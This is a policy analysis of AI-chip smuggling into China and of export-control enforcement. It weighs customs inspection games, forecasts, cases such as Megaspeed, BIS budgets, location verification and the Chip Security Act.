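The formula treats *p* as fixed, but customs and smugglers respond to each other. An inspection game models this interaction mathematically. *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019) describes an early version in which customs officers in a speedboat try to catch a smuggler's motorboat crossing a strait. Later models added false alarms and inspections that miss a violation.

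In a simple version of the game, neither customs nor smugglers can settle on a fixed choice. Smugglers will use any kind of crate that customs never opens. If customs always opens that kind and always finds the chips, smugglers will stop using it, and the inspections become a waste of time. Customs then cuts them back, and the smugglers return. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), the solution of such a game typically involves chance. Each side acts with probabilities that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

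Suppose an opened illicit crate leads to a seizure 40% of the time, as in the example above, and the smuggler breaks even when the probability of seizure is 25%. Customs must then open 62.5% of illicit crates to bring the smuggler to that point. That rate is far too high for general cargo but possible for a narrow stream, such as heavy electronics from new exporters. Customs must also consider the inspections worthwhile. If opening a crate costs $200 and stopping an illicit one is worth $1 million to the government, then at the same 40% seizure rate, opening crates pays when more than one in 2,000 is illicit.

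In this model, a harsher penalty mainly reduces the number of inspections. With a penalty of 10*c* instead of 2*c*, customs needs to open only 21% of the crates, but the illicit share still settles at one in 2,000. Staffing at real customs services depends on budgets and other duties, so they probably don't adjust inspections so neatly, and a harsher penalty could well reduce smuggling too.

Smugglers can also easily probe predictable rules with harmless test shipments. If officers open only crates with high scores, a test shipment that arrives unopened shows that the same paperwork will work next time. If officers also open 5% of all crates at random, twenty test shipments would all arrive unopened 36% of the time, and the next crate would still have a 5% chance of being opened.

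The timing of checks can also reveal the inspection plan. In some inspection games, the inspector has a fixed number of checks to use over a longer period, and the smuggler keeps count of them. If an officer has two checks for ten nights and uses both in the first week, the smuggler can safely move goods on the remaining nights. A monthly quota of crate openings at an airport would have the same weakness if forwarders could tell when officers had filled it.

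### Rerouting and splitting

Smugglers can also change routes. Suppose two airports handle the same amount of cargo, and one opens 10% of it while the other opens 1%. The average is 5.5%, but a smuggler who knows the rates will use the second airport and face a 1% risk of inspection. Spreading the same number of inspections evenly would raise that risk to the average. Where customs services in different countries don't coordinate, the weakest route largely determines the risk for any smuggler who can reach it cheaply.

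Smugglers also decide how much to send. *A stochastic game framework for patrolling a border* (2022) lets them choose from a continuous range of actions instead of a short list, and has the patroller weigh immediate gains against later ones. The authors consider this more realistic for drugs, oil and weapons. It suits chips too, since a smuggler can send 50 servers together or one at a time.

At a detection probability (*p*) of 2%, a single shipment of 50 servers has a 2% chance of total loss. If the smuggler sends them separately, total loss is practically impossible, but the chance of losing at least one is 64%. The average loss is one server either way. Splitting therefore suits a trader whose main fear is bankruptcy better than one whose main fear is an investigation. It may also lower *p*, because a single crate of electronics looks more ordinary than a pallet load, though each extra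 waybill costs money and leaves another record.

### How much to favour high-risk cargo

*Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013) gives another reason to inspect some low-risk cargo, which holds even if smugglers don't react. The paper assumes that exactly one item in a group is illicit and that the inspector knows each item's probability of being that one. The aim is to find the illicit item with as few inspections as possible.

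If the inspector can line up all the items and check each one once, the best method is to start with the most suspicious and work down. Often that isn't possible, because items arrive in no particular order and the inspector may draw the same one again. The best method is then to select each item with a probability proportional to the square root of its probability of being illicit. An item that is 100 times as likely to be illicit as another should be inspected ten times as often.

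Suppose ten crates each have a 5% chance of being the illicit one, and 1,000 others each have a 0.05% chance. Hoogstrate and Klaassen's formulas give these averages if inspecting the illicit crate always reveals it.

| Method | Average number of inspections needed |
|---|---|
| Check each crate once, most suspicious first | 258 |
| Random, weighted by the square root of the risk | 605 |
| Random, weighted by the risk itself | 1,010 |
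| Random, all crates equally likely | 1,010 |

Weighting inspections by the risk itself is no better than ignoring the risk, because the inspector keeps going back to the same suspicious crates. If officers sometimes fail to recognise the illicit item, they should more often inspect the kinds of item they find hard to recognise. The square-root rule depends on accurate risk estimates, which customs services don't have for chips. Customs can also usually record which crates it has opened, so in practice it should do better than the rule. The rule makes more sense for regular traders, because officers repeatedly inspect their new shipments.

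### A worked example from nuclear smuggling

Some of the most detailed research on inspection and deterrence concerns nuclear weapons in shipping containers. *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* (Haphuriwat et al., 2011) examines whether the United States could deter an attack without inspecting every container. *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* (Shan and Zhuang, 2014) restates and extends the 2011 paper's model.

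The government announces how many containers it will inspect and how it will retaliate, and the smuggler then decides whether to try. Inspectors choose containers at random and detect a weapon in an inspected container with probability *r*. If the smuggler has one weapon, the share of containers that the government must inspect is

(1 ÷ *r*) × (*v* − *a*) ÷ (*v* + *F*).

Here *a* is the cost of getting and smuggling the weapon, *F* is the loss from retaliation after a failed attempt, and *v* is the smuggler's gain from success minus the loss from retaliation for it. The break-even formula for chips is the same except for the detection term.

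The researchers' best estimates are $3 trillion for the damage from a successful attack, which the smuggler counts as a gain, and $2.98 trillion for the cost of retaliation. The difference, *v*, is $20 billion. The table assumes that *a* is $1 billion and that an inspection always finds the weapon.

| Retaliation the smuggler expects | Share of containers to inspect |
|---|---|
| After a success only | 95% |
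| After a success, and $50 billion after a failure | 27% |
| $50 billion after a failure only | 98% |

At the model's estimate of $30 per inspection, checking 27% of 12 million containers would cost about $98 million a year. If inspectors found only half of the weapons in the containers they checked, they would have to inspect 54%. If the smuggler expects retaliation only after a success, even a 90% detection rate would make deterrence impossible, because inspectors would have to check more than 100% of containers.

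In this model, a smuggler who sends five weapons in separate containers, at five times the cost, is harder to deter. The required share rises from 27% to 73%, because only one weapon has to get through. By contrast, a chip buyer who orders 50 servers wants nearly all of them, so delivering only one would be a commercial disaster.

The threat also has to be believable. In Shan and Zhuang's model, the government decides after a smuggling attempt whether to retaliate as it threatened. It retaliates only if that would leave it better off than breaking its word, counting both the damage to its reputation from backing down and any public reward for keeping the promise. If the smuggler expects the government to back down, the government must inspect at least as many containers as before, and often all of them. An empty threat can also persist in the model if it deters the attempt that would have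 tested it.

The dollar figures are little more than guesses, and a state's response to a nuclear attack has no close equivalent in the chip trade, but penalties and inspections substitute for each other there too. The Cross-border Research Association's review raises a practical objection that also applies to chips: law enforcement agencies don't publish what retaliation would cost a criminal, so criminals can't base their decisions on it. Smugglers don't know the detection probability *p* either. They respond to the risk they believe they face, and a widely reported seizure may increase that perceived risk more than a secret improvement in risk scoring.

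### What a 2023 forecast assumed about customs

Grunewald and Aird wrote *AI chip smuggling into China* (2023) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They tried to predict how many chips would get through, when there was still little evidence to go on. They considered two methods that China-linked groups might use. Many shell companies could each buy a few chips from distributors, or a few front companies could run real cloud businesses, buy servers in bulk and send most of them to China. In both cases, the smugglers would relabel the goods and probably fly them out.

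The IAPS study assumed that about 2% of the chips would be lost on the way, with a 95% interval of 0.1% to 12%. This matches the illustrative *p* above, but it also includes chips damaged in transport or sold on black markets outside China, so the assumed risk from customs was lower. The study started from a rule of thumb that inspectors check one shipping container in ten, then cut this sharply because officers had no training in telling controlled chips from others and would often notice nothing wrong. If inspectors check 10% of shipments and cause at most a 2% loss, they stop at most one in five of the illicit shipments they inspect.

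The one-in-ten figure came from a newspaper report that didn't specify whether customs or the shipping companies did the inspecting. The figure was also for sea containers, while the authors expected most chips to go by air. One in ten seems high as the share of containers that officers open, given that CBP scans only about 2% of those entering American seaports.

The forecast depended very little on the share of chips assumed lost. For the cloud companies, the study's central guesses were that two fronts would each buy 8,000 chips a year and divert 80% of them. If 2% of the diverted chips were lost, about 12,500 would reach China, close to the study's simulated median of 14,000. With no losses, the total would be about 250 higher, and with 12% lost, it would fall to about 11,300.

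The 2023 forecast, based on both methods and an earlier estimate, was that 5,500 chips would reach China in 2025 if China-linked groups aimed for large-scale smuggling, with an interval of 150 to 200,000. Later estimates, including the one that Grunewald co-wrote for CNAS, are far higher. Epoch's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, about 50 times the 2023 forecast and above its interval.

The study's biggest error was probably its estimate of how much a front company could buy. It assumed that fronts would avoid orders large enough to make the news and put the upper limit at 60,000 chips a year. The diverted servers in the Super Micro case held about 80,000 chips by Epoch's count, and Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 in under three years, though it denies smuggling any. The study also expected fronts to keep about a fifth of their chips so that an inspector would find a working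 data centre. Prosecutors say the Super Micro group used dummy servers instead.

Later cases broadly support the low estimate of losses at customs. The first 60 boards in Operation Gatekeeper apparently reached Hong Kong without trouble. The two seizures in Kuala Lumpur show that officers can recognise AI servers declared as computer components, but they don't show how often officers opened a similar crate and let it through.

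Grunewald and Aird also predicted that if more than 25,000 advanced chips a year were reaching China, there was about a 70% chance that BIS would suspect large-scale smuggling within a year. Flows probably passed that level in 2024, when newspapers were already describing the trade. Suspicion didn't lead to quick action, though. The Commerce Department didn't restrict Megaspeed until 17 months after federal agents had visited it.

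## Should chip enforcement rely on customs? The arguments premise by premise

Federal spending on policing export controls came to $122 million in 2025, according to Jack Burnham of FDD in CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026). He notes that a single smuggling case involved $2.5 billion. Burnham wants enforcement to move "from the airport gate to the factory floor", so that sellers vet their customers more closely before any chips reach customs.

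The full case against relying on customs has four premises:

1. Officers examine too little cargo.
2. Diverted chips can look lawful at the border.
3. Smugglers change routes when one border tightens.
4. Checks before the sale or after delivery find more diverted chips per dollar.

If all four premises are true, customs should have a minor role in chip enforcement. The premise that officers can examine too little cargo is true of general freight, where diverted chips are so rare that even a good risk score flags mostly lawful shipments. But in a narrow stream of server shipments, officers could examine most of the flagged cargo.

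### Can diverted chips look lawful?

They can on the way in, as Megaspeed's history shows. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, recounts it from *New York Times* reporting. In October 2023, the Commerce Department blocked AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, Megaspeed passed from one executive's holding company to a newly registered company in Singapore. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

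Megaspeed had no customers at the time and had never run a data centre. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, then raised billions of dollars and spent it on AI chips. Sellers needed no licence because the buyer was, on paper, Singaporean. Customs would have seen correct paperwork for a Singapore company importing servers.

The same method has worked on a larger scale with chips made to order. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, allegedly used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips.

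But the cargo still has to travel to China, unless the diverter plans to rent out the computing power. Under Malaysia's permit rule, a diverter there has to apply for a permit, ship without one or declare the servers as something else. The last two give officers grounds to act. So the premise is sound for the import but much weaker for the re-export, except in Hong Kong, which doesn't enforce American licences.

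### What smugglers did after earlier controls

There is some evidence on how buyers and smugglers adapt, although much of it comes from allegations and press reports.

| New obstacle | What reportedly happened next | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023: US ban on sales to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere | Megaspeed moved to a Singapore owner within weeks | Owner |
| May 2025: planned US licensing rule | The Super Micro group hurried to ship before the deadline | Timing |
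| June 2025: Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list | Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers | Seller |
| July 2025: Malaysian exit permit | Servers without honest papers still passed through Kuala Lumpur in 2026 | Little that is visible |

Only the Malaysian permit was a border measure, and it is the hardest to assess. Customs found falsely described servers at Kuala Lumpur airport 11 and 15 months after the permit rule began, so at least one network still thought the route worth using. Other networks may have stopped using it. Taiwanese prosecutors describe a batch of B300 servers that went through Japan and Hong Kong, probably after the rule took effect, but nobody has shown that the exporters chose that route because of the rule.

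In theory, smugglers should reroute readily. Suppose Malaysia raises the chance of seizure from 2% to 20% while another hub stays at 2%. For a shipment of servers that sells for $2 million in China, switching to the other hub saves an average of $360,000. Another flight for half a tonne of cargo costs a few thousand dollars. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* estimates that setting up a new shell company to receive the cargo also costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days.

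Tighter border controls probably displace small consignments to new countries more easily than they displace the large schemes that account for most of the alleged diversion. A shell company can't easily order $500 million worth of servers, because it needs credit, a plausible data centre and a seller who will deliver. Large schemes may also need a warehouse and a firm to repack the goods. All of this is harder to move to a new country than a few crates.

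Controls can also tighten on several countries at once. The American licensing rule of November 2026 covers four countries in Southeast Asia, so smugglers cannot easily switch from one to another. If they do reroute, India and Japan are two places to look. The rule covers neither, although C4ADS found restricted chips passing through India.

### Checks before the sale

How customs enforcement compares on value for money depends on what the alternatives can do. In 2025, CNAS recommended that chip companies and distributors strengthen their checks, require the distributors they supply to do the same, and report their actions to BIS. It also suggested that BIS require notification of every export, re-export or change of ownership of a controlled AI chip.

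Sellers can see things that never appear on a waybill, such as Megaspeed's tiny balance sheet, but the evidence that they act on them is weak. Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed didn't bind Nvidia's customers, and McGuire suggests that some of Megaspeed's later chips may have come from Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese server maker. US export controls don't stop Chinese firms from buying AI chips inside the United States, so companies can sell to Aivres without a licence. Burnham wants Congress to close this gap with a legal duty to scrutinise customers.

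Nvidia's position has changed. Burnham quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's management, or at least Huang himself, probably became aware around 2025 that some chips were possibly being smuggled. According to McGuire, Huang also said that Nvidia could not be held accountable for which companies its customers sold to. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, asked whether such companies can be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

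A legal duty that covered every resale would make it harder to pass responsibility down the chain. But companies that profit from the sale would still do the checking, and McGuire takes the Megaspeed affair as a warning against handing enforcement to them. Paying their employees for tips is one way to find out what they overlook. Senator Warner's office (2026) announced in May that the Senate had passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers, but the House still had to act. The idea has at least one good precedent, since a tip got investigators into the warehouse in Operation Gatekeeper.

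### Visits after delivery, and who pays for them

In an end-use visit, an official goes to the buyer's premises to see whether the goods are there and who is using them. A visit can catch a buyer whose import papers were perfect. The United States has very few export control officers abroad to do this work. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) puts their number at 12 in June 2025, with a plan for 30. By the fiscal 2027 budget request there were 25, and BIS wanted more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More guards, no guides*. These officers cover all controlled goods, not just chips.

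Agents at home also have heavy workloads. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put the average at 26 cases and 19 leads per agent. The bureau's budget has risen since then, but by less than the bureau wanted. The 2026 figures below come from Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025), Axios, and Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*.

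| Fiscal year | BIS budget | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Enacted | $191 million |
| 2026 | Requested | $303 million |
| 2026 | Senate committee's bill | $211 million |
| 2026 | Received | $235 million |
| 2027 | Requested | $450 million |

These totals include licensing and other work, so they aren't directly comparable with Burnham's $122 million for enforcement. The 2027 request would add 290 agents, 57 staff for leads and prosecutions, 38 engineers and 40 officers abroad. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress to grant the increase. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves in fines. That may be true when the offenders are large American companies, but a shell company with an empty bank account can't pay a fine.

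The request for $151.9 million to hire the agents and the overseas officers allows a rough comparison with customs. It works out to about $460,000 per post, so each visit would cost $4,600 if an officer made 100 a year. The other numbers in this table are invented, and the table assumes that every check succeeds.

| Check | Cost of one | Share that finds diversion | Cost per find |
|---|---|---|---|
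| Open a random crate from all cargo | $200 | 1 in 5,000 | $1 million |
| Open a crate from a stream of server shipments | $200 | 1 in 25 | $5,000 |
| Visit a buyer of AI servers | $4,600 | 1 in 50 | $230,000 |

Visits easily beat random crate openings. Whether they beat focused targeting depends on how many servers each find uncovers. If a crate holds one server, a visit matches focused targeting once the front company has diverted 46 servers, and the larger alleged schemes involved far more than that. However, a visit uncovers the diversion after the servers have left, whereas an officer at the airport can still stop the shipment.

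Visits also fail if the buyer has time to set out dummy servers, as in the alleged Super Micro scheme. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, lists "periodic" audits as one way to check on chips. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, sensibly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that periodic audits need not be random or unannounced, and that a buyer with notice can rearrange the evidence.

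### Finding a chip by its reply time

Location verification is a way to check on chips without sending anyone. The leading method uses "landmark" servers at known places. A landmark sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the landmark times the round trip. Since nothing travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

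Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a request and gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 km away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. Delaying the reply only makes the chip look further away. To fake a nearby location, a smuggler would need a machine near the landmark that could reply using the chip's secret credentials.

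Timed signals can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell whether it is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes the 20-mile figure to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Satellite positioning would be more precise in the open, but AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that its signals are easy to fake and often can't get through the walls of a data centre.

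Estimates of the cost differ. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It found that timed signals would be cheaper than physical inspections as the number of chips grows, and would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also warned that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention, and that inspectors would still have to follow up the leads. BIS already has 45 cases and leads per agent, so more leads are useful only if it gets more staff.

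Critics raise two other problems. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. That is correct, but it is only an objection to relying on location alone. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* raises the security concern that the new features would give attackers a way in.

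Supporters answer that the bill can't be read as requiring a kill switch, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the clause they rely on. The clause addresses Nvidia's slogan of "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware", but engineers could still make mistakes in the reporting software. To address a separate weakness, conflicts of interest, CSET proposes that a certified third party run the system instead of the seller.

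A chip can also stay offline, but its failure to respond could still be useful to customs. A diverter has to unplug a server to ship it, so if a group of servers in Malaysia stops responding, or arrives there and never comes online, customs has a reason to look at heavy electronics leaving the country that week. The method would work best if someone passed these warnings to the airport within hours.

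### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and in March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the version that Rehman quotes. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Options include timed signals and on-site audits, so the act wouldn't necessarily put location tracking in every chip.

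The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's people had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, supports the bill and mentions a demonstration on Nvidia H100s.

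On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, but Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no date for the requirement. The requirement would presumably not apply to a reseller that never runs a cloud, like EarthMade or Hsu's company in Houston. Nvidia also said that it would keep visiting customers to check that products were where they should be.

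As of early December, the act was close to passing. Leaders in both chambers had agreed to add it and two other bills to the annual defence bill, and Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the other bills would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. McGuire expected all three to pass by the end of the year. Even if they did, the act's one-year deadline means its security requirement might not apply until the end of 2027.

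### Hidden trackers and borrowed analysts

Investigators can also track the cargo. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers, on the boxes or inside the packaging or the machines. A tracker can show the whole route, including the last leg that American officers never see, which can help prove a case. But someone has to suspect the shipment first, and people in the trade told Reuters that they search for the devices. No public figures show how many shipments carried trackers or how many cases they helped to solve. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine that opposes the export controls, took the tracking as a sign that even the Trump administration recognised the controls' limits.

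Intelligence could help investigators decide which shipments to follow. *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (Chung, 2025) proposes placing about ten people from the CIA, the National Security Agency and similar bodies with BIS's enforcement staff. BIS now gets intelligence through occasional emails, calls and briefing books, or through temporary teams formed for a single case. Permanent analysts could map smuggling routes and hidden ownership before a sale. Chung, a former intelligence officer, thinks agreements between the agencies would be enough, with no new law or budget.

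Companies may fear that intelligence officers will read the trade secrets they give to BIS. Chung would keep company reports separate from intelligence work and have inspectors general oversee both. The Commerce Department also faces internal friction because it both promotes and restricts exports. Chung replies that better intelligence would allow narrower restrictions, aimed at particular networks. The proposal is cheap and plausible, but Chung supports it mainly by analogy with the Treasury's work on terrorist financing after 2001. No trial has produced results that could be compared with those of customs targeting.

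### The case for focused targeting

Most of these alternatives would give customs better information, which is the basis of the argument on the other side:

1. AI servers are few, costly and heavy, and most fly through a handful of hubs.
2. Permit laws make unlicensed transit an offence in itself.
3. One seizure can expose a whole network.
4. Officers can target shipments with sellers' serial numbers and intelligence.

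If these premises are true, focused targeting is worthwhile even though general inspection isn't. Malaysia already acts on parts of this argument through its permit rule and airport checks.

**Smuggled servers are few, heavy and sent by air.** Epoch's estimate of 280,000 smuggled chips in 2025 would fill 35,000 eight-chip servers, weighing about 4,500 tonnes. That is about 96 servers a day across all routes. But lawful traffic is far larger. Airlines carry roughly 70 million tonnes of cargo a year, and if IATA's 7% share for AI-related goods applies to weight, smuggled servers make up about a thousandth of that category. Officers therefore can't treat all AI hardware as suspicious. They can concentrate on re-exports and transit cargo, where lawful traffic is much smaller. Few lawful buyers import a server to Malaysia and fly it out again within weeks, and exports from Malaysian server factories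 come from known addresses. Smugglers could respond by sending loose cards, which are lighter but would need a server at the destination.

**Permits.** A transit country may not want to enforce permit rules. Data centres accounted for 43.9% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, as Teoh reports, and many of their customers are Chinese. However, chips that leave the country earn nothing for its data centres, so stopping them costs the industry little. Suspicion of diversion also hurts the industry. After the Megaspeed revelations in November, bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled while lenders waited to see what Washington would do. Permit records should also help the trade ministry with its checks on Megaspeed, at least for chips that left after July 2025.

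**Exposing a network.** Malaysian customs linked its two airport seizures, which somewhat supports this premise, but the first seizure apparently didn't stop the syndicate. The information from a seizure has to reach people who can arrest the organisers or cut off their supply. If Malaysia gave Nvidia the serial numbers of the June servers, for example, Nvidia could trace the first buyer and stop further sales.

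**Serial numbers and intelligence.** The argument for relying on customs is weakest on access to data. Nvidia knows the first buyer, BIS can audit the chip's location and American intelligence may know the front company, but the officer inspecting the crate works for Malaysia and may not have any of this information. Chung suggests removing sensitive details from intelligence so that allies can use it, and widening the existing channels with partners such as Taiwan. For serial numbers, a simpler option would be for Nvidia to tell a customs officer whether a particular server was sold for use in Malaysia, without revealing its whole customer list. Nvidia would need a contact who answers at night, California time, because the flight won't be held until morning there.

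### Is smuggling too small to undo the controls?

The choice between customs and other methods would matter less if smuggling could never reach a dangerous scale. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and supports the controls, argued in a January 2025 essay that a $1 billion trade can be hidden, but one of $10 billion or more is hard to hide, and that a million chips may be physically difficult to smuggle. An earlier forecast by CNAS (2023) also suggested a limit, with about 4% of the AI chips made worldwide reaching China illegally in 2025 in the best case for smugglers.

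Later estimates are close to Amodei's threshold, with Epoch's median for 2025 worth about $8.7 billion. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 and equates them to one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. American companies own far more in total, but a Chinese developer that could use the chips together might be able to train a leading model instead of having to wait.

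A buyer who can't get servers past customs may still be able to rent them, unless the new rule on remote access prevents it. Malaysia has 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. If half of that serves Chinese customers, and all of that half ran H200s at about 1.5 kilowatts each with cooling, it would power roughly 470,000 chips. Much of the capacity surely runs ordinary computers, so the real number is lower.
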